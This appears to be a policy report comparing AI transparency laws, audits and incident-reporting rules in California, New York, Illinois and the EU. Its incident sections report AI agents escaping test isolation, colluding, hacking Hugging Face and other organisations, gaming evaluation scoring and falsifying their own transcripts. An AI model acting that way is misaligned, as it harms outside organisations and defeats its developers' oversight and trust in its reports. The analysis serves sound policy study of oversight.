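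Under the product framing, governments need technical staff to buy AI systems, enforce existing laws against companies that use them, and judge when those laws are enough. Under the agent framing, they also need staff who can quickly recognise a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock use the emergency in *AI 2027* to argue for hiring more experts than current rules require, since a government cannot recruit them during a crisis.

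Both camps also want better measurement, but they hope to learn different things from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and they want more evidence about how AI is used and how it fails. They also compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements effectively ruled that out. Research might likewise show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero. *AI 2027* focuses more on how close companies are to automating AI research.

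*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the comparison of AI risk to an asteroid. An asteroid follows a single path, but the danger from AI depends on billions of future decisions about how to use it, which makes it more like the danger of nuclear war. The critic has a point about misuse. But experiments can at least partly answer whether training produces systems with hidden goals, so the asteroid comparison fits misalignment better than it fits AI risk as a whole.

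### Two theories of agreement without shared reasons

The philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religious and moral beliefs could live under one political system without constant struggle. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. He contrasted this with a truce between groups that would each impose their views if they could, like Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. A truce lasts only as long as the balance of power, but an overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because the group that gains power still has its own reasons to support the principles.

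If the AI measures rest on an overlapping consensus, they should outlast a political victory by either camp. This seems plausible for whistleblower protection, since neither camp would gain from repealing it. But Rawls was describing agreement on the basic principles of a constitution, not on reporting forms. The two AI camps also rely partly on forecasts, which events can disprove more easily than moral and religious beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade. Their reasons for a rule could then disappear while the other camp's reasons remained, and the rule would probably survive but change to suit the camp that had been right.

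The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a particular outcome or rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people may all support protecting endangered species, some because they believe humans owe something to nature, some because they value stable ecosystems, and some because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein also described the opposite pattern, in which people agree on an abstract principle such as equality but not on what it requires. His idea implies that agreement on the AI measures will hold while people's different reasons support the same policies, and that it will come under strain when a new case forces people to return to those reasons.

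In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to an earlier split in AI policy, between researchers concerned about the harms of present systems and those concerned about the long-term future. They proposed that the two communities cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different reasons for supporting them. They noted that such agreements resemble Rawls's overlapping consensus, but cautioned that they are brittle, work best as a stopgap, and may settle on principles too vague to guide anyone. The split persisted, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp in 2024, largely during the fight over California's safety bill.

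The joint essay can be criticized as vague because Narayanan, Kapoor and Kokotajlo agree that there should be an auditor but don't say what should happen after the auditor finds a problem. If an auditor found, halfway through training, that a model was deceiving its testers, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see a fault to fix and monitor, while Kokotajlo might see a reason to stop the training run.

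*AI is Not Normal Technology* allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may have reached the right policies, but from the wrong premise. It argues that because AI is so unusual, its defensive uses must keep pace with attackers, and the United States and the West must keep control over its direction. The first reason leads to the same support for defenders that Narayanan and Kapoor want. The second is hard to reconcile with their programme of competition and dispersed control, so the critic could agree with them on funding for cyber defence but oppose them on open-weight models.

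Rawls's account therefore fits the question of whether these measures should exist better than Sunstein's, because each camp has reasons to want them that don't depend on the other's support. Sunstein's account is the better guide to how people will argue over the measures' details and what to do with the information they produce.

### Those who stay outside

Some people reject even these light duties. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies may develop AI without asking the government first. As Winter and Bullock describe his view, the state should enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through soft tools such as voluntary standards. This would rule out a new legal duty to publish or report. Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer but take the history behind his view seriously. They think excessive regulation of nuclear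 power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that reactors could have prevented.

They reply that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI may have military uses of similar importance. This persuades only people who already think AI could become that powerful, which a convinced libertarian can deny. The example of nuclear power is also weak, because the rules that made reactors expensive were far heavier than a duty to publish a safety plan. The underlying disagreement is about whether a light duty will stay light. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the fear that regulators who are given new powers will invent reasons to use them, and their answer is oversight by elected politicians.

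This camp's most ambitious attempt in the United States Congress was a ban on state enforcement of most AI laws, included in a budget bill in June 2025. The ban was first set at ten years and later cut to five, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Senators could also have voted against it to avoid taking power away from the states, so the vote does not show that all 99 wanted AI rules.

People on the other side want a ban on AI research, a treaty to stop frontier development, or a licensing system like the one for new medicines, under which companies could build only systems they had already proved safe. Some of them argue that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. On that view, a halt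 also risks enormous losses, so the argument no longer favours one.

In April 2026, they also made a practical appeal to these opponents. They wrote that a treaty against frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future, and urged its supporters to back the lighter measures while continuing to campaign for it. Kokotajlo did something similar by signing the joint essay eight months before his group published its far stricter Plan A.

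A campaigner who believes that only a halt will prevent catastrophe might still oppose a transparency law, because a halt could become less likely if voters concluded from the law that the government had dealt with the danger. Bommasani and colleagues report a worry among scholars about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. Bommasani and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how officials will analyse the disclosures and act on them, but that would satisfy such a campaigner only if officials could stop a company from training its next model.

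## Transparency requirements and audits

A transparency law can require an AI developer to publish information, report it to a government agency, or open its files to an independent auditor. These duties place different burdens on the developer, and different people can use the results.

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model sometimes disables the software that monitors it. If the law requires publication, the company might state in a release document that it found and reduced a risk of the model evading oversight. Customers, journalists and lawyers can use that sentence, but rivals and attackers can too, which gives the company a reason to keep it vague. In a confidential report to an agency, the company can say how often the model did this and under what conditions. This exposes the company less, unless the report leaks, but nobody benefits unless officials read and understand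 it. An auditor can check the published sentence against the test records. An audit burdens the company most, because it has to pay the auditor, take engineers away from other work and show its secrets to outsiders. The public usually sees only the audit's conclusions.

### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied much of it. The law covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

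SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses its own policy on each topic, but it must follow the plan and publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days.

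Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

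Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model that gives a way to contact the company, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company can put this information in its system card, a document that many developers already release with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

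Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office. Public records law does not require the state to release either.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no release report breaks the act but cannot be fined under it.

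Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of internal models. A summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, describes annual independent audits that the enacted text does not contain. These changes made the bill cheaper for developers, but they also removed outside checks and public information about models that nobody outside the company can use, both of which matter a great deal under the agent framing.

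### New York: the same duties with a dedicated office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed into law in March 2026. The amended text repeats most of the definitions and publication duties in California's SB 53 almost word for word, so a company that complies with SB 53 will already have done most of what RAISE requires.

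The main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the running costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Filing is a form of registration and does not require passing a safety test. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or $365,000 a year.

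The New York office can also require more reporting or publication if it finds that doing so would help safety and transparency. California gave no agency a comparable power, though its Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of the companies and models covered. New York can adapt faster when a disclosure proves useless, but its law also contains a specific clause that people can object to if they fear light requirements will become burdensome.

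Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois: annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds independent audits to the same structure. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and told reporters that Congress should pass something similar (Daily Herald). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but delays some duties, including the audit, until 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

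A developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and may see all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can impose security rules, such as banning note-taking and copying or requiring the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

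The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, and the developer may still redact the report if they ask to see it. The auditor is therefore the only outsider with a clear right to see everything. Skipping the audit carries the same fines as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

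Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a possible turn from disclosure to verification. But the auditor only has to check compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. This means checking whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe. It is also harder to catch a company breaking a vague plan. The company chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even when this year's fee is fixed.

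California addressed part of this problem in September 2026 with a law about AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of an AI system's compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at that company in the previous twelve months. Their reports must also list gaps in the evidence or access they had, so readers could tell if the company had withheld something.

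AB 1405 does not require developers to commission audits, and it requires auditors to give their reports only to the company. SB 53 requires only that developers describe how they use outside assessors. California will thus regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits a year before California's auditor registry has to open. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry.

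Auditors also need standards to audit against. AB 1405 directs them to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, as CIO Dive reported when Newsom signed both bills. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write the standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It would have set one level for minimum compliance and a higher one reflecting the best safety practices. An audit at the higher level would come closer to judging whether a plan is good enough.

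### The European Union: report to the regulator

The European Union relies more on confidential reporting. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

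Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework much like California's and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. Before they put a model on the market, they also submit a Model Report, which describes the model, the risks the company looked for and the tests it ran. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. In most cases the company must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

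The Model Report is more demanding than any document the American states require from a developer about a single model. But the public sees less of it than of a California release report, so its value depends on the AI Office's staff. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $3 million in New York and Illinois.

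| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Models above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories with models presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
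| Published | Framework, release report | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary |
| Sent to government | Incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus ownership | Same as New York | Framework, Model Report, incidents |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

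### Washington: an abandoned rule and a voluntary accord

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or if they had a very large computing cluster. They would then have answered questions about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Winter and Bullock considered this rule a light burden. It rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, and it never took effect.

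In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this voluntary review to the mandatory Biden-era requirement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, Associated Press).

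A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. On paper this goes beyond SB 53, which doesn't require an auditor. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company that dropped its auditor would face no penalty under it. Still, the companies have shown they are willing to say publicly that they can bear an outside audit, which weakens any later argument that a legal requirement would be ruinous.

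### What each camp would learn

The people who would regulate AI as a product want to know how customers use a model, where it fails in practice, what data the company trained it on, and what losses it might cause. The state laws give them little of this information. A release report lists a model's intended uses but not its actual ones. A hospital choosing an AI system could find out whether the developer had tested the model for help with biological weapons, but not how often it misreads a patient's notes. All three acts also exclude falls in a company's share value from the damage that can make a risk catastrophic. Other laws in California and the EU fill part of the gap on data by requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

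People who see AI as an autonomous agent most want to know about internal models, training methods, how fast capabilities are rising, and the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The state laws cover the kind of danger this camp worries about, since two of the three kinds of catastrophe they list involve AI acting without human control. But most of what companies publish under these laws comes out when a model is released, which is when the product camp expects the danger to begin, and it consists of summaries. No state requires a company to disclose its training methods or how much its AI systems speed up its own research. Only the EU's Model Report resembles a safety case, and it goes to the regulator.

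Requiring companies to publish all of these items, in order to satisfy both camps, could fail the weak test of no-regret. Usage statistics would probably pass, because they help customers and give a dangerous system nothing new. Training methods are a harder case, because publishing them could help rivals catch up faster, and under the agent framing a closer race is more dangerous. Reporting them confidentially to an agency can pass the test, since it avoids most of that harm and still lets the government see what is coming. Kokotajlo would disagree, since he wants openness about everything except the weights, presumably because he fears a company that leads in secret more than one whose rivals can copy it.

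### A model that never leaves the company

Internal use is a hard case for these laws. A company could train a model above the threshold, use thousands of copies of it for a year to do research, and never release it. The agent camp worries most about such a model, and the joint essay in Asterisk shows that Narayanan and Kapoor also see danger in rapid progress that outsiders cannot observe.

In California, the company would not publish a release report, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Its published framework would have to explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The public could read the framework but would not know that the model existed. The Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable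 schedule that the company chose. A company that made no assessment would have no summary to send, though it might be breaking its own framework. The office's annual report to the legislature covers incidents but not these summaries.

New York's version is slightly stronger, since the office must approve any schedule other than quarterly, can share the summaries with other parts of government, and could require more by rule. Illinois goes further, with the only one of the state laws that lets an outsider check a company's claims about an unreleased model. Its auditor could check whether the company had sent its summaries and followed its own rules for internal models, and the public would see a redacted account of the result.

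Transparency reports and audits can become outdated if AI develops quickly. In *AI 2027*, research speeds up fourfold only two months after the first sign that a model might escape. A quarterly summary might arrive in time, but an annual audit would probably describe a model the company had already replaced. On the product view, this delay matters much less because products follow research advances slowly.

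A company could also avoid most of the duties by selling very little. A well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model and kept it for research could have revenue below $500 million, unless a large affiliate raised the total. It would then not need a framework, a summary of internal risks or an audit. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the fines for not reporting them apply only to large developers. The revenue test protects start-ups from paperwork, as the product camp wants. It also exempts a laboratory that has no customers and aims directly for superintelligence, which may be the developer most worth watching if AI is an autonomous agent. A test based on how much a developer spends on computing would cover such a laboratory without covering small firms that use other people's models, though it would need regular updating.

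The EU's rules also depend on whether a model is placed on the market. The Model Report is due before that happens, and the AI Act's preamble suggests that a model used for purely internal processes does not count as placed on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue about whether a model that designs the company's next product is "essential" to it. The abandoned Commerce Department rule would have avoided this question by requiring companies to report on training whether or not they planned a release.

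### Evidence on quality and compliance

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may come from new and harder questions, so it does not prove that companies became more secretive. They were least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business, although IBM is not competing at the frontier and may have less to lose.

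All of this predates SB 53's first year. Companies scored worst on subjects that the state laws on catastrophic risk do not cover, so full compliance with SB 53 might raise a developer's score only a little. The California legislature made a similar observation to justify the act, finding that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

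Companies have begun to publish documents to comply with SB 53. Anthropic released a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, separate from its existing voluntary safety policy. Separating the two makes legal sense because a company can promise more in a voluntary policy if breaking it does not bring a fine, but readers then have to check which promises are legally enforceable.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its published framework required at that risk level. OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune, it said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on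 its own over long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked.

The complaint was possible only because SB 53 had made the framework public and binding. An outside group could compare what OpenAI had written with what it did, and customers and competitors could follow the argument. But the group had no access to the tests behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy, and only the attorney general could sue. An Illinois auditor could examine those tests, but would have to decide which reading of the framework was correct before saying whether OpenAI had complied.

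Official evidence will come slowly, since California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's on 1 January 2029. The summaries will contain only anonymised, combined figures, so readers will learn how many incidents the states reviewed but probably not which companies had them.

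## Incident reporting

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, unlike an AI company's safety framework, which describes the dangers the company expects. Both camps want incident reports. People who see AI as a product mainly want to learn of harm to users, while people who see it as an autonomous agent mainly want to learn of systems that escape control. A reporting system designed for one kind of event can easily miss the other.

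### Seven design choices

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, medicines, nuclear power, rail and pesticides. They count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. They identify seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table applies these choices to two American systems, one for medicines and medical devices and one for aviation.

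| Choice | Options | Medicines and devices | Aviation's voluntary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Mostly manufacturers, to the regulator | Pilots and other staff, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
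| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for manufacturers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The regulator knows which company reported | The agency removes identifying details |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Regulatory action is possible | Shared warnings, with little risk of punishment |

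The levels of risk form a sequence. If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine, that flaw is a hazard. When a hospital starts using the chatbot, the hazard becomes a situation, because the flaw can now harm patients. A wrong dose that a nurse notices in time is a near miss, and one that harms a patient is a harm event.

### Medicines and aviation

Drug and device makers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about certain adverse reactions and malfunctions. Patients and doctors may report too, but manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90 per cent of the FDA's central database, MedWatch, according to an estimate cited by Wei and Heim. A doctor who sees one patient with an odd rash can't tell whether a new drug caused it, but a regulator can start to investigate once it has two hundred similar reports.

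This approach suits those who see AI as a product, because they expect harm to be spread among many users. Information about pesticide harms is scattered among farm workers, poison control centres, laboratories, hospitals and state governments, and American agencies have built a large network of reporting channels to collect it. Wei and Heim expect AI to need something similar, since companies in almost every industry use the same models.

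In aviation, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had NASA run the system, and NASA does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports.

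Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. The case for collecting them is stronger if AI is seen as an autonomous agent, since a harmless escape may be the only warning before a damaging one.

But the aviation model has already failed with railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, again with NASA in charge, and only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because the companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions, which help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes.

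It is hard for one reporting system to serve both learning and accountability, because people describe their mistakes freely when they expect no punishment, while a regulator needs the power to punish companies that hide them. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals well, and suggest building separate ones. In aviation, for example, airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, staff can report near misses to NASA, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate.

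### What the law counts as an incident

California and the European Union both require AI developers to report incidents, so the definition of an incident decides what officials learn. SB 53, California's transparency law, uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the first three, and an article by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes the threshold for the last (LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*):

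- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage).
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

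Only the law's clause on deception applies before anyone is harmed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law sets a high threshold, which campaigners for tighter regulation want to lower.

The EU's AI Act calls an incident "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
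- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU thresholds are much lower than California's, since a single death is enough. But legislators wrote them for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the duty to report serious incidents involving those models relies on the older definition.

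The European Commission, which enforces the rules on models, used its guidelines to try to close the gap. It interprets "serious incident" to include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks or the copying of a model's parameters to outside systems, including by the model itself. The Code of Practice has a similar clause for the companies that signed it. Neither document binds courts, but the Commission says it will enforce the rules according to its guidelines.

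### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

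OpenAI, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the safety research group Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Some falsified the transcripts of their own work, according to LawAI. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the breach.

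This event is close to what the agent camp has been warning about. Applying SB 53's definition to it gives a surprisingly weak result:

- **Theft of weights.** The breach was an attack by the models, and no public account describes anyone stealing their weights.
- **Catastrophic harm.** Nobody has reported deaths, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered an injury.
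- **Deception.** The falsified transcripts fit the description, but OpenAI would have to decide whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

LawAI argues that no developer can make that last judgement with confidence. A company might answer that an attack carried out for a test score is little evidence of a mass-casualty risk. Someone who expects AI to become an autonomous agent would answer that hundreds of agents acting together against their developer's instructions is what a rising risk would look like. The two views therefore lead to different answers about whether the law required a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law (Counsel Stack), so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

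LawAI found no public data to settle whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach had crossed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will match today's strongest ones, and the reporting duty will not cover them.

Experience elsewhere suggests that companies exploit such uncertainty. Wei and Heim describe an American rule that required carmakers to hand over documents about safety defects but didn't make clear which ones. Manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for one of those problems. Some states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states closed that loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

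Under the EU Act's own wording, the breach probably doesn't count either, because Hugging Face isn't legally critical infrastructure and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects. But LawAI argues that the Commission's extension must cover models as attackers as well as targets, because its examples include a model copying itself out. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since it lists cyber offences among the risks that signatories must manage. The breach must also be "serious", and LawAI cites the number of agents and their escape from isolation as reasons to think it was.

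The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI said the internal model was "not intended for public release", so that model alone might not have triggered any duty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. The incident began before that release, although the agents didn't reach Hugging Face's systems until two days after it. On a narrow reading of the Act, the duty to report the breach depended on the release. Some lawyers think the date matters less, because a model destined for the EU market has to comply from the start of its development.

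Counting from 20 July, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, more than three weeks before the investigators published anything. A report filed then would have given the state little information. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. Companies may amend their reports but are not required to, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe AI incidents a company could file a brief notice quickly and add its findings later.

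### Incidents with less publicity

Two earlier incidents came to light after the Hugging Face breach. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached. OpenAI apparently did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and LawAI says OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the Australian one.

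LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The RubyGems incident seems to fit the Commission's reading, since packages that steal credentials are a form of cyberattack, but a company could argue that this one was not serious. Publicity may also have mattered. Hugging Face had announced its own breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but both suggest that regulators are least likely to hear about events nobody else has noticed.

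Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. It said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In his order responding to the incidents, California Governor Gavin Newsom complained that agents had hacked companies, in some cases "undetected for months". A reporting deadline can't help in such cases, because it is counted only from when the company discovers what has happened.

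### Proposed repairs

Newsom signed that order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. One item was to redefine critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The order also asked about independent evaluators inside the laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

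The governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. After a shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

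The recommendations are not binding, and California had adopted none of them by late November. Saxena reported on 26 November that Newsom's staff had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed before he left office (*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). The package therefore combined 48-hour incident reports, which both camps support, with measures that divide them. A legislator who sees AI as a product could easily vote for the reports and still oppose a shutdown power or a cap on AI research.

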